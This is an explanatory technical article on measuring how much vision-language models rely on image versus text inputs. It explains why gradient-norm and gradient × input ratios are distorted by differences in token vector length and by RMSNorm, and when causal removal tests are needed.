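# Comparing image and text tokens by gradient attribution: where the ratios fail and when to use causal tests

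## What an attribution ratio between image and text claims

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a photograph and a question about it, the model generates an answer from both. An attribution method assigns each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output, and an attribution ratio compares the numbers for the image with those for the text. Statements such as "the model relies 80% on text" come from these ratios.

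People want a ratio of image to text attribution because models can neglect either input. Vision-language models describe objects that aren't in the picture (hallucination) and answer questions about pictures from the wording alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark accuracy does not distinguish a model that used the image from one that already had the answer from the question. In robotics, the concern is often that policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements can ignore the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained only on images succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received instructions. Work reviewed in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) also found the opposite shortcut, in which the instruction selects a familiar movement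 and vision only adjusts how it is carried out.

### One picture and one question

A model might be given a photograph of two dogs on a beach and the question "How many dogs are there?" *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an input is usually processed. A vision encoder, a network already trained on images, cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. One common encoder cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A projector, often a single linear map or a small multilayer network, then converts each patch's vector into an image token, a vector of the size the language model uses.

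A tokenizer splits the question into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up each piece in its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The retrieved rows are the text tokens. The language model's layers process the image and text tokens together as one sequence, so text positions can use information from the image positions. At the last position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. If "two" has the highest probability, it is the model's answer.

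Training raises the probability of the right words in captions or answers. The simplest recipe freezes the vision encoder and the language model and changes only the projector's weights. This objective doesn't require image tokens to resemble rows of the embedding table. Krojer and colleagues matched image tokens from 15 models to the most similar rows, and a language model judged the resulting words meaningful for only 32% of the tokens. The figure rose to 68% when they matched the same tokens to vectors the language model computes internally for text in the context of a sentence.

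A text token can therefore take only as many values as the table has rows. An image token can lie anywhere the projector puts it, and it shifts slightly when the pixels change slightly. This affects any score that describes tiny changes, because a tiny change to an image token corresponds to a possible change in the photograph, while a tiny change to a text token leads to a point between the rows that no wording of the question can produce.

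### Scores for single tokens

Every score below starts from one output number, such as the logit of "two". If *x* is the vector of one token, the gradient *g* of the output with respect to *x* is a vector of the same size. Each entry of *g* is the rate at which the output changes with the matching entry of *x*. Adding a small vector *δ* to *x* changes the output by about *g* · *δ*.

The gradient norm ‖*g*‖ is the length of this vector. It gives the largest change in output per unit of shift in the token's vector, in any direction. Gradient × input is the dot product *x* · *g*. It extends the slope at *x* in a straight line to estimate how much the output would drop if the token's vector shrank to zero. The estimate is exact only if the model is linear between *x* and zero. With *x* = (3, −1) and *g* = (0.2, 0.5), the gradient norm is about 0.54 and gradient × input is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. *Attention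 Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that a norm is never negative, whereas gradient × input separates tokens that push the output up from tokens that push it down.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to handle functions that level off. The user chooses a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image or text vectors of zeros. The method moves the whole input in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way. Each token's score is the dot product of its average gradient with *x* − *b*, where *x* is the token's real vector and *b* is its baseline vector. The scores of all tokens add up to the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

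Fisher information describes how a very small shift in a token's vector affects the whole distribution over next tokens, instead of one logit. It is a matrix *F* for which ½ *δ*ᵀ*Fδ* approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after a shift *δ*. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, say that the gradient measures sensitivity, while gradient × input and integrated gradients measure saliency. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make nearly the same distinction with a model of capital after ten years, *C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an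 extra euro adds far more to the final capital in the second investment. But if an investor holds 1,000 euros in the first and 50 in the second, the first accounts for 1,050 euros of the final capital and the second for 500, so the two measures rank the investments in opposite orders, each of which is right for a different decision.

### From token scores to a percentage

Suppose a picture gives four image tokens with gradient × input scores of 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, and a question gives three text tokens with scores of 1.6, −0.9 and 0.7. The usual procedure is to add the absolute values for each modality, which gives 0.8 for image and 3.2 for text. The attribution ratio is then 0.8 / 3.2 = 0.25, and text's share of the total is 3.2 / 4.0 = 80%, the figure reported as "80% on text".

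Dropping the signs changes the split. If the signs stay, the image scores cancel to zero and text receives the entire 1.4 that remains. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) computes a split between image and text from integrated gradients, with a black image and padding tokens as the baseline, and sums absolute values over each kind of token. Completeness holds for the signed scores, up to the error of averaging over only eight steps, but not for their absolute values, so the percentages divide a total that is no longer the difference between two outputs.

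Whether scores are summed or averaged over tokens matters even more, because image tokens far outnumber text tokens. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces a model's outputs back to its training examples, highlights this imbalance. Suppose the 576 image tokens of the dog photograph have an average absolute score of 0.01, and the 24 text tokens, which include the question and its surrounding prompt, average 0.06. The image scores sum to 5.76 and the text scores to 1.44, so the image's share is 80%. Comparing the averages instead gives text a share of about 86%, because the average text token scores six times as high as the average image token. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) avoid part of this difficulty by choosing the number of patches so that image and text sequences have similar lengths.

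Their scores are Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a token over all sets of other tokens that could already be present. By this measure, the text share is 87% for BakLLaVA on the question-answering dataset VQA. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) reports a text share of 59% on VQA for LLaVA-1.5, whose design BakLLaVA follows. It counts only the information that one input carries and the other lacks, and its shares exclude whatever arises from combining the two. The language models and samples also differ, but even if they were the same, there would be no reason to expect these two definitions to give the same number.

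### What "relies on" can mean

Readers tend to take a text share of 80% as an answer to whichever question they had in mind. Some may be asking about sensitivity, meaning whether the probability of "two" would change if the image vectors shifted slightly. Others may be asking about removal, meaning whether that probability would fall without the photograph. Still others may be asking whether the answer is right because of the image, so that a photograph of three dogs would produce "three".

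An input can have a zero gradient even when removing it would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both zero, but setting *x* to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a vision-language model that is already certain of its answer may have small image gradients because the image has determined the answer.

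Removing an image requires deciding what counts as a missing image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish replacing the absent part with a reference value from averaging over what it would probably be, given the rest. In the dog example, the first might mean using a black picture, and the second might mean averaging over the kinds of picture that usually come with such a question. The two methods agree in general only if image and text are statistically independent, and a question about a photograph is almost never independent of the photograph. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a reference value, replacing all image tokens or all text tokens with padding tokens and recording the drop in the log-probability of the model's answer.

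Even after that choice, removal effects may not divide into shares. One example is the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers and which Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose. Suppose *x*₁ = 1 stands for the image, *x*₂ = 3 stands for the question, and the baseline is zero. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two removal effects add up to 2, although removing both inputs lowers the output by only 1. Integrated gradients give the image all the credit, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues find it somewhat subjective to prefer one of these results to the other. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that gradient-based scores support causal claims only under conditions that authors rarely state.

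Saying that a model is right because of the image is a stronger claim, and none of the scores defined above can support it, because none of them uses the correct answer. Parcalabescu and Frank count this as an advantage, since it lets them measure how much a model uses the image even when its answer is wrong, but it also means the share can't show that the image is the reason for a right answer. They note that "two" is the most frequent answer to "How many ...?" in a well-known question-answering dataset, so a model can get the number of dogs right just by giving the most frequent answer.

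Comparing accuracy with and without the image comes closer to showing whether a model answered because of the image. On ordinary benchmark questions, Singla and colleagues found that six open models answered 40 to 69% correctly with the image and 5 to 9% without it. Declining to answer without the image would presumably count as wrong, so the lower figures may understate how often a model could have guessed correctly. Other models answer anyway, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) calls a response a "mirage" if it reads as if grounded in an image the model never received. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the image a model needs. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) dropped 75% of the image tokens at random and found almost no change in accuracy on POPE, a benchmark for hallucinated objects, so coarse cues may be enough for that benchmark.

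Robot policies give the clearest case of an input affecting a model's output without the model acting on what the input says, though here the input is the instruction rather than the image. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) left a simulated scene unchanged and rewrote the instruction to name another object within reach. Four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in only 0.5 to 13.0%. Yet when a random sentence replaced the instruction, the success of one policy, π0.5, on the original tasks in the same group fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Simple classifiers could also identify the newly requested object from the policies' internal vectors with high accuracy. But according to an analysis of attention, the mechanism through which tokens draw on one another, the instruction tokens contributed little to the actions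 compared with the visual inputs. A measurable effect from replacing the instruction therefore doesn't show that the robot follows it.

### Vector length inside the language model

The scores for single tokens use each vector as it appears in the sequence, including its length. Many current language models, however, contain RMSNorm layers, which divide each entry of a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, then multiply it by a learned factor. The division preserves the vector's direction but removes information about its original length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13) before the multiplication.

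The vector's length is lost only on a side path, however. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of placing the normalisation. The original transformer added the output of each sublayer (attention or a feed-forward network) to the token's vector and then normalised the sum, which reset the length every time. A pre-norm transformer normalises a copy of the vector, computes the sublayer's update from that copy, and adds the update to the original vector. Developers prefer this arrangement because deep networks train more easily when the main path is not normalised.

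The length thus carries over from layer to layer, and it determines how far an update can turn a token's vector. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns it by 45 degrees. The same update turns a vector of length 20 by about 3 degrees. Image tokens usually enter the language model with longer vectors than text tokens. In the four models that Li and colleagues measured, they were several times to dozens of times longer. Updates of equal size therefore change the direction of image tokens more slowly.

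## Measuring the difference in vector length

Any comparison of image and text gradients should begin by measuring the lengths of the image and text vectors at the point where the analyst will take the gradient, because each layer's updates change the ratio between those lengths. Even at the input, the vectors a model uses can differ in length from its stored embeddings. Gemma language models, for example, multiply each embedding they retrieve by the square root of the vector size before the first layer, so for vectors of 2,048 entries, lengths read from the stored matrix are about 45 times too small.

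### Four models before and after the projector

Li and colleagues measured vector lengths on 1,000 samples from three image benchmarks, MMBench, POPE and MMStar. They first measured vision encoders and language models separately. Four common vision encoders produced vectors with mean lengths between 29 and 72, while the embedding rows of three language models had mean lengths between 0.80 and 1.38. They then measured image tokens before and after the projector in four complete vision-language models. The table gives the means and standard deviations, and its last column is the ratio of the mean after the projector to the mean for text.

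| Model | Image, before projector | Image, after projector | Text | Scale gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.71 ± 16.87 | 39.96 ± 45.58 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484.24 ± 3,882.82 | 56.88 ± 25.73 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 137.93 ± 34.43 | 4.78 ± 2.21 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.44 ± 4.58 | 4.58 ± 2.03 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

LLaVA-1.5 has the shortest image vectors of the four models before the projector and the second longest after it, behind Qwen2.5-VL. Its projector lengthens the vectors on average, whereas the other three projectors contain normalisation layers and shorten them by factors of about 61, 29 and 10. A gap of more than 5 still remains in every model. Normalising inside a projector doesn't determine the final length, because any linear layer that follows can lengthen the vector again.

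The figures in the text column are uncertain. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a mean of about 0.83 for text in LLaVA-1.5, using 5,000 image-text pairs from the COCO dataset. This is lower than Li and colleagues' 1.08, probably because they averaged over the embedding matrix, where a rare word fragment counts as much as "the", while Qi and colleagues measured tokens that occur in real text. Dividing by 0.83 instead of 1.08 raises the ratio from 37 to 48. It is safer to divide by the mean length of the text tokens in the prompts under study.

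That set shouldn't include the markers that some models place around an image. In Qwen2-VL, the opening and closing markers have lengths of about 2.5 and 2.3, compared with an average of 0.68 for all embedding rows. No row in the text-only version of the model is longer than about 1.03. Li and colleagues take the long markers as a sign that training adapted them to long image tokens.

### Where the gap comes from

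Much of the difference exists before developers join the two models. Vision encoders are usually deep pre-norm transformers, in which vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer. Their pre-training matches images with captions and does not adjust the output to the scale of another language model's embedding rows.

Training the projector does little to close the gap in vector length between image and text tokens. The language model's sublayers work on normalised copies of the vectors, so length can affect the loss only through the residual stream. Lengths may even increase. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) studied non-text tokens with very large norms and found that token norms grew during training.

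Vector lengths also depend on the language model. Krojer and colleagues paired three language models with three vision encoders and trained only the projector for each of the nine pairs. Image tokens were longer than text tokens in all nine, often by one to two orders of magnitude. With OLMo-7B, the longest tokens of either kind reached about 1,000. With LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B, some image tokens exceeded 100,000.

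Krojer and colleagues then examined the longest image token in each pairing. Its length came from large values across all 3,584 to 4,096 entries, and those values were roughly 100 times larger for LLaMA3 and Qwen2 than for OLMo. Krojer and colleagues suggest that projectors learn very different scales for different language models. However, the factor of 100 compares single extreme tokens from different depths. LLaMA3's longest tokens were at the input, while those of OLMo and Qwen2 were at layer 24, so much of the length in Qwen2 may have built up after the projector.

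### Why means mislead

In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation of image-token lengths (45.58) exceeds their mean (39.96). Lengths can't be negative, so this wide a spread suggests a long upper tail. Qi and colleagues' plots are consistent with this, with image-token lengths ranging from about 10 to 1,000 and text-token lengths from about 0.3 to 1. The ratio of image to text length could therefore be anywhere from about 10 to more than 1,000, depending on which two tokens an analyst picks.

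A few very long token vectors can greatly increase the mean length. If 575 image tokens have length 50 and one has length 100,000, the median is 50 but the mean is about 224, which is not close to the length of any token.

More outliers form inside the language model. A massive activation, or spike, is a value thousands of times the typical size in one of a few fixed entries of a token's vector. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) ran 300 photographs through each of 25 open models. They found spikes on image tokens in ten of the models, in 1.7% to 100% of the images depending on the model. Text has spikes too, usually at the first token. In their example from Qwen3-VL-8B, the text token spikes at block 6 and an image token at block 16. A scale gap computed from means would fall at block 6 and rise at block 16, even if the ordinary tokens hardly changed.

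Image spikes are also unstable. Across six common corruptions, such as noise and changes in brightness, Ngnawé and colleagues found that 3,152 spikes appeared and 476 disappeared, although the models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 73.5 to 96.5% of runs. The mean length at a deep layer can therefore differ sharply between two nearly identical photographs that get the same answer.

A usable measurement includes the median, 5th, 95th and 99th percentiles, and maximum vector length for each kind of token at every layer where the analyst takes gradients. The scale gap is the ratio of the medians. The first token and the image markers belong in a separate group.

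Ngnawé and colleagues measured the lengths of image-token vectors at the language model's input in the ten models with image spikes, which include versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Pixtral. Published figures for the length gap in other recent open models seem hard to find, but an analyst can measure it with one forward pass per prompt. Outsiders can't measure it in closed commercial models because they don't have access to the internal vectors.

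### Queries, keys and values

Some analyses compute gradients inside the attention layers, where each token has a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how strongly tokens attend to one another, and values carry the content that attention passes on.

Researchers disagree about whether the difference in vector length at the input affects attention. Qi and colleagues argue that long image tokens distort the attention scores and weaken the effect of position, which leads to poor spatial reasoning. Li and colleagues object that a pre-norm model normalises each vector before it computes queries and keys, which removes the original length. This is correct, but queries and keys can still differ in length because their lengths depend on the direction of the normalised vector.

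In *OScaR*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of queries, keys and values to compress the ones a model stores. Lengths varied more in multimodal models than in text-only models. In some cases, vectors had similar lengths within each kind of token but very different lengths between kinds. In others, a few tokens had exceptionally long vectors. Su and colleagues show these patterns in plots for one example image.

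When they rounded the keys of LLaVA-1.5 to two bits, the mean squared error for image tokens was 0.0245 if image tokens shared a rounding scale only with each other and 0.0587 if they shared it with text. For text tokens it was about 0.06 either way. In their error model, the error grows with the square of the range of values in a group, so text keys seem to span a wider range than image keys. At the model's input, however, image tokens are about 37 times as long as text tokens.

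### Do long vectors turn more slowly?

Equal updates turn longer vectors less, and Li and colleagues claim that this slows the processing of image tokens. They treat one layer's update as a vector of length *C* at an angle *φ* to the token's current vector *h*. Only the part of the update at right angles to *h* turns it, and the angle of rotation *θ* satisfies

tan *θ* = *C* sin *φ* / (‖*h*‖ + *C* cos *φ*).

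The same assumptions imply that the relative gap narrows with depth. In LLaVA-1.5, the mean length is 1.08 for text tokens and 39.96 for image tokens. Ten updates of length 1, each at right angles to the current vector, would increase these lengths to about 3.3 and 40.1, so the ratio between them would fall from 37 to 12.

Li and colleagues assume that image and text tokens receive updates of the same size and at the same angle within a layer. Pre-norm design makes equal sizes plausible, but the update still depends on the vector's direction. They then argue that image tokens turn too slowly to line up with the text tokens that should attend to them. This step treats the direction of turning as random, which is hard to accept because a trained model's updates should bring related tokens together.

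As evidence, they compared each token's direction in consecutive layers. Image tokens turned less than text tokens, and the difference was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have the large gaps, than in the models with small ones. This is a correlation across a handful of models that differ in many other ways. Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens changed more slowly when they compared each token with its own input vector. By layer 4, the cosine similarity for text tokens had often dropped below 0.4, while for image tokens it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the similarity for image tokens fell from 0.96 to 0.10, so image tokens can change slowly at first and still change a lot overall.

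Krojer and colleagues offer a competing explanation for the slow change in image tokens. They suggest that the vision encoder has already combined information from across the picture, leaving the language model less to do. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) give a similar account of PaliGemma-3B and also measure the size of each update. Updates to text tokens rose sharply at layer 7 while updates to image tokens stayed flat, and text tokens again changed much more in the last layer. The assumption of equal updates therefore fails in those layers, where text tokens would have moved further even if all vectors had started at the same length.

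Li and colleagues report an exception to their claim. Ovis 2.5 builds image tokens from a visual vocabulary whose rows have a mean length of 64.00, against 1.38 for text, yet its image and text tokens turn at about the same rate. This may be only weak evidence against the claim, because the formula uses the length of the tokens, which could be far below that of the rows. An Ovis image token is a weighted average of vocabulary rows, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. For example, an equal mix of 100 unrelated rows of length 64 would have a length of only about 6.4.

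### Changing the length

Retraining a model with shorter image tokens is a better test than comparing finished models. Li and colleagues added a LayerNorm between the projector and the language model of a LLaVA-style system. A LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean, rescales the result, and multiplies it by a gain. They set the initial gain so that image tokens started at the average length of text embeddings.

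With Llama-3.2-3B as the language model, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. The vectors for image and text tokens also changed direction at more similar rates. The largest improvement, from 45.2 to 53.2, was on MMLU, a text-only test. MMLU prompts contain no image tokens, so faster changes in the direction of image token vectors can't explain that result directly. The added layer must have changed what the language model learned in training.

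Qwen2.5-7B responded less, and its average over five image benchmarks stayed at 63.7, because the tiny gain factor also shrank the training gradients reaching the projector and the encoder. When Li and colleagues scaled those gradients back up, the average rose to 64.8. They used one random seed throughout, so a one-point difference could be due to chance.

The initial gain was essential. With the default gain of 1, a LayerNorm gives a vector of *D* entries a length of about √*D*, or 64 when *D* is 4,096. Li and colleagues also tried this default, and after the first stage of training the gain still implied a length of about 53, roughly fifty times that of text. Having a LayerNorm therefore doesn't prove that a model's gap is small. The cybersecurity model in *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) has a LayerNorm at the end of its projector. Its developers added it to bring image tokens to a scale comparable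 with text and keep them from dominating or vanishing in the first attention layer. That model is also pre-norm, so any benefit must come through the main path.

Ngnawé and colleagues changed token lengths without retraining. Before the first layer, they scaled the image tokens in one quarter of the picture to a tenth of their length without changing their directions. In six models, the spike then appeared in that quarter on 33 to 79% of the images that had a spike, compared with 9 to 19% without the change. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Pixtral-12B, the spike did not move there. Length can therefore change what a language model computes, even if the slow-turning explanation is wrong. Rescaling the attribution scores afterwards may put image and text in the same units, but the gradients still come from a model that processed the image tokens at their original length.

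## How vector length enters gradients and gradient × input

If one token's vector is 40 times as long as another's, its gradient is often about 1/40 as large. This can happen because the model stores vectors at a larger scale and the next layer scales them back down (a change of units), or because a layer divides each vector by its own length (normalisation). Normalisation also pushes gradient × input towards zero, whereas a change of units does not affect it. Derivations and numerical examples without a named source are original and follow from the definitions.

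### A change of units

Suppose one model computes *f*(*x*). A second model stores the vector as *cx*, divides it by *c* in the next layer and then does the same computation, so the two models give the same output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the stored vector is *g*/*c* in the second model, where *g* is the gradient in the first. Gradient × input is the same in both models, because (*cx*) · (*g*/*c*) = *x* · *g*.

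With *x* = (3, −1), *g* = (0.2, 0.5) and *c* = 10, the stored vector becomes (30, −10) and its gradient becomes (0.02, 0.05). The gradient norm falls from 0.54 to 0.054, while gradient × input stays at 0.1.

Gemma language models make a change of this kind when they multiply embeddings by a constant, which is about 45 for vectors of 2,048 entries. This makes the gradient norm of a text token about 45 times larger at the stored embedding than at the first layer's input, although gradient × input is the same at both points. An analyst who took text gradients at the embedding matrix and image gradients at the first layer would overstate the text's gradient norm relative to the image's by a factor of about 45.

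A change of units doesn't explain why image and text tokens have different gradients at the same point in the same model. The same weights process both, so a fixed division by *c* would apply to both. RMSNorm, however, divides each token's vector by a different number. If that number were fixed for each token, gradient × input would be unaffected. But RMSNorm recalculates the number whenever the vector changes, which does affect gradient × input.

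### The RMSNorm Jacobian

For a vector *x* with *d* entries, RMSNorm computes

*y* = *Dx* / *r*, with *r* = √(‖*x*‖²/*d* + *ε*).

Here *D* is a diagonal matrix of learned gains, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which the entries of *y* change with the entries of *x*. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, derive it as

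*J* = (1/*r*) *D* (*I* − *xx*ᵀ / (*dr*²)),

where *I* is the identity matrix. If *p* is the gradient of the output with respect to *y*, the gradient with respect to *x* is

*g* = *J*ᵀ*p* = (1/*r*) (*I* − *xx*ᵀ / (*dr*²)) *Dp*.

When *ε* is negligible, 1/*r* equals √*d*/‖*x*‖, and the expression in brackets is a projection that removes the component of *Dp* along *x*.

Doubling the length of *x* without changing its direction leaves *y*, *p* and the projection unchanged. Only 1/*r* changes, so the gradient halves. For a single token, the gradient norm is therefore proportional to 1/‖*x*‖. This holds only roughly between different tokens, because they usually also differ in direction and in *p*. Chen and colleagues prove that the norm of *g* is always at most the norm of *p* times the largest absolute gain, divided by *r*.

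Zhang and Sennrich (2019) described the 1/length factor when they proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, but they were studying how the layer affects training. In their setting, RMSNorm follows a weight matrix. Multiplying the input by *δ* scales the part of the gradient that comes from normalisation by 1/*δ*. The gradient of the weights also contains the input, which grows by *δ*, so the two factors cancel and the weight gradient stays the same. Attribution uses the gradient with respect to the token's vector, which has no factor of *δ* to cancel the 1/*δ*.

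LayerNorm behaves in much the same way. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) show that its gradient is approximately inversely proportional to the length of its input vector. They ran 600 prompts about pronouns through a language model and found that the average length of these vectors varied widely between layers. They conclude that any approximation of the gradients has to account for these lengths.

### Why gradient × input tends to zero

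Suppose the output depends on *x* only through its normalised copy. For small *t*, multiplying *x* by 1 + *t* changes the output by about *t*(*x* · *g*), so gradient × input is the rate at which the output changes as the vector gets longer. That rate is zero because RMSNorm removes the length. The projection in the Jacobian produces this result by leaving a gradient at right angles to *x*.

A token with a score of zero may still matter, because turning its vector in another direction could change the answer completely, and gradient × input doesn't measure that. The method is meant to estimate how much the output would drop if the vector shrank to zero. A score of zero is accurate for partial shrinking, since the output stays the same until the vector has almost vanished.

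The constant *ε* leaves a small remainder. Multiplying out the formula gives

*x* · *g* = (*ε*/*r*²) (*y* · *p*),

so a fraction *ε*/*r*² of the score at the normalised copy survives. Take *ε* = 0.00001, the value Chen and colleagues use in the models they train, and vectors of 4,096 entries. About 3.9% survives for a text token of length 1, compared with 0.0026% for an image token of length 40. If the two tokens had equal scores at their normalised copies, the text token would get about 1,500 times the score of the image token, purely because of a constant that is there for numerical stability.

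Dunefsky and Cohan seem to reach a different result. In their analysis, the length also cancels in the dot product, but the remaining value depends on an angle and is generally not zero. They get this result because they leave out the projection, which hardly changes the gradient's direction. For three tasks, they compared gradients computed with and without the LayerNorms and found cosine similarities of about 0.998 or more.

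Leaving out the projection gives a good approximation of the gradient's direction, but not of its dot product with *x*. If the cosine similarity between *Dp* and *x* is 0.05, removing the part along *x* turns the vector by only about 3 degrees, but the dot product drops to zero because only that part contributed to it. Leaving out the projection is equivalent to treating the divisor *r* as a constant, which is also the idea behind one of the repairs for these scores.

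### Two tokens with equal influence

The scores can diverge widely even in a small example. Suppose a model divides an image vector and a text vector by their respective lengths, takes the dot product of each result with *a* = (0, 1), and outputs the sum. Both vectors point along (0.8, 0.6), but the image vector has length 60 and the text vector has length 1. Each token adds 0.6 to the output, so the total is 1.2.

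The gradient for each token is the component of *a* perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6), divided by the token's length. That component is (−0.48, 0.64), which is divided by 60 for the image token and by 1 for the text token.

| | Image token | Text token |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (48, 36) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Gradient | (−0.008, 0.0107) | (−0.48, 0.64) |
| Gradient norm | 0.0133 | 0.8 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
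| Sum of absolute products | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| Drop in output if the direction becomes (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Replacing either direction has the same effect, but the text accounts for 98% of the total gradient norm. Gradient × input is zero for both, so its ratio is undefined. In a real model, the two values would be small numbers produced by *ε* and rounding, and software would still return a ratio.

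The sums of absolute products agree with the replacement test. To get them, the analyst multiplies the vector and the gradient entry by entry and adds the absolute values of the products. For the image token, the products are 48 × −0.008 = −0.384 and 36 × 0.0107 = 0.384. They cancel in gradient × input, but their absolute values add up to 0.768.

This agreement depends on the symmetry of the example. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that both vectors lie along the first axis, the image vector is (60, 0) and its gradient is (0, 0.0133) or its negative. Every product is then zero, although the tokens and the output have not changed. A sum of absolute products therefore depends partly on the coordinates the model uses to store its vectors.

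Gradient scores can fail even when the vectors have equal lengths. Suppose the text vector points along (0, 1), the direction of *a*. It then adds 1 to the output, and turning it to (1, 0) removes that contribution, a larger effect than the image's 0.6. But the text vector can't point any further along *a*, so its gradient is zero, and so is every gradient-based score in the table.

### Why later updates make the result approximate

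A pre-norm transformer normalises a token's vector many times. Google's *Gemma explained*, for example, lists two RMSNorm layers in each block of PaliGemma's language model and another before the output layer. At a given layer, the unnormalised vector is *h* = *x* + *u*, where *x* is the token's original vector and *u* is the sum of the updates so far. Lengthening *x* makes it larger relative to *u*, which changes the direction of *h*, so gradient × input is no longer exactly zero.

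The size of this error follows from the geometry. Consider only the effect that passes through one later layer, and hold *u* fixed. Ignoring *ε*, the gradient *g* at that layer is at right angles to *h*, so

*x* · *g* = (*h* − *u*) · *g* = −*u* · *g*.

If *u* is also at right angles to *x*, the absolute value of this score is at most

*K* *ρ* / (1 + *ρ*²), with *ρ* = ‖*u*‖/‖*x*‖.

*K* = √*d* ‖*Dp*‖ measures how strongly the output depends on the normalised copy. With ‖*u*‖ = 1, the limit is 0.5*K* for a text token of length 1 and about 0.017*K* for an image token of length 60. Gradient × input still favours the text token, by a factor of up to 30 for equal *K*. The limit is highest when the token and its updates are equally long, and falls as either becomes longer than the other.

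Suppose the model in the two-token example adds such an update, (0.6, −0.8), to each token before normalising it. The update has length 1 and is at right angles to both tokens. Gradient × input is then 0.0135 for the image and 0.495 for the text, so the text gets 97% of the total. Changing the direction of the original image vector to (1, 0), while keeping its length and the update the same, lowers the output by 0.600. The same change to the text vector lowers it by 0.306. The image therefore has about twice the effect of the text when its direction is replaced, but the text's gradient × input score is about 37 times the image's.

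The text score is high because the update points away from *a*, and a longer text vector would outweigh the update and raise the output. An image vector of length 60 already outweighs the update, so making it longer would barely raise the output.

In a full model, *u* is not fixed, because each update depends on normalised copies of the token and of other tokens. The direction of a short vector is also easier to change. The gradient at the input sums the effects of every layer where other tokens attend to this one, and each effect depends on the token's length at that layer. If updates had reduced the length ratio between image and text tokens in LLaVA-1.5 to 12 by some layer, attention to these tokens at that layer would give gradient norms about 12 times apart, all else being equal.

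How close gradient × input comes to zero thus depends on the size of the updates before the layers where the image matters. Shanbhag and colleagues compared the image tokens of PaliGemma-3B in consecutive layers. The average cosine similarity stayed high through layer 10, then fell to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. That is a turn of about 24 degrees, which requires an update at least 0.41 times as long as the vector it changes. Attention from the last position to the image tokens peaked at layer 16, so much of the image's effect on the answer may come after these large updates. Gradient × input for image tokens may therefore be well above zero in this model.

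Shanbhag and colleagues also found that the length of the feed-forward contribution to image tokens jumped from around 100 to around 400 in the last layer. These large updates can't affect the next word, because the last position has no later layer in which to attend to the image tokens.

### Totals that no longer add up

Reporting image and text attribution as percentages suggests that the scores have completeness, also called conservation, as integrated gradients do. Gradient × input has this property in a linear model without constant terms. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, tested whether it holds in transformers by comparing the sum of the scores at each component's inputs with the sum at its outputs.

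For LayerNorm, they prove that

sum at the inputs = (1 − Var / (*ε* + Var)) × sum at the outputs,

where Var is the variance of the inputs. Subtracting the mean preserves the sum, but dividing by the standard deviation removes nearly all of it unless *ε* is large. The fraction that remains is *ε* / (*ε* + Var), which matches the *ε*/*r*² for RMSNorm. Ali and colleagues define the variance over the activations of a channel, and their centring step averages over tokens. In that version, the loss applies to a sum over tokens, and single tokens can keep large scores. Language models with RMSNorm use a separate divisor for each token, so the loss applies to each token separately.

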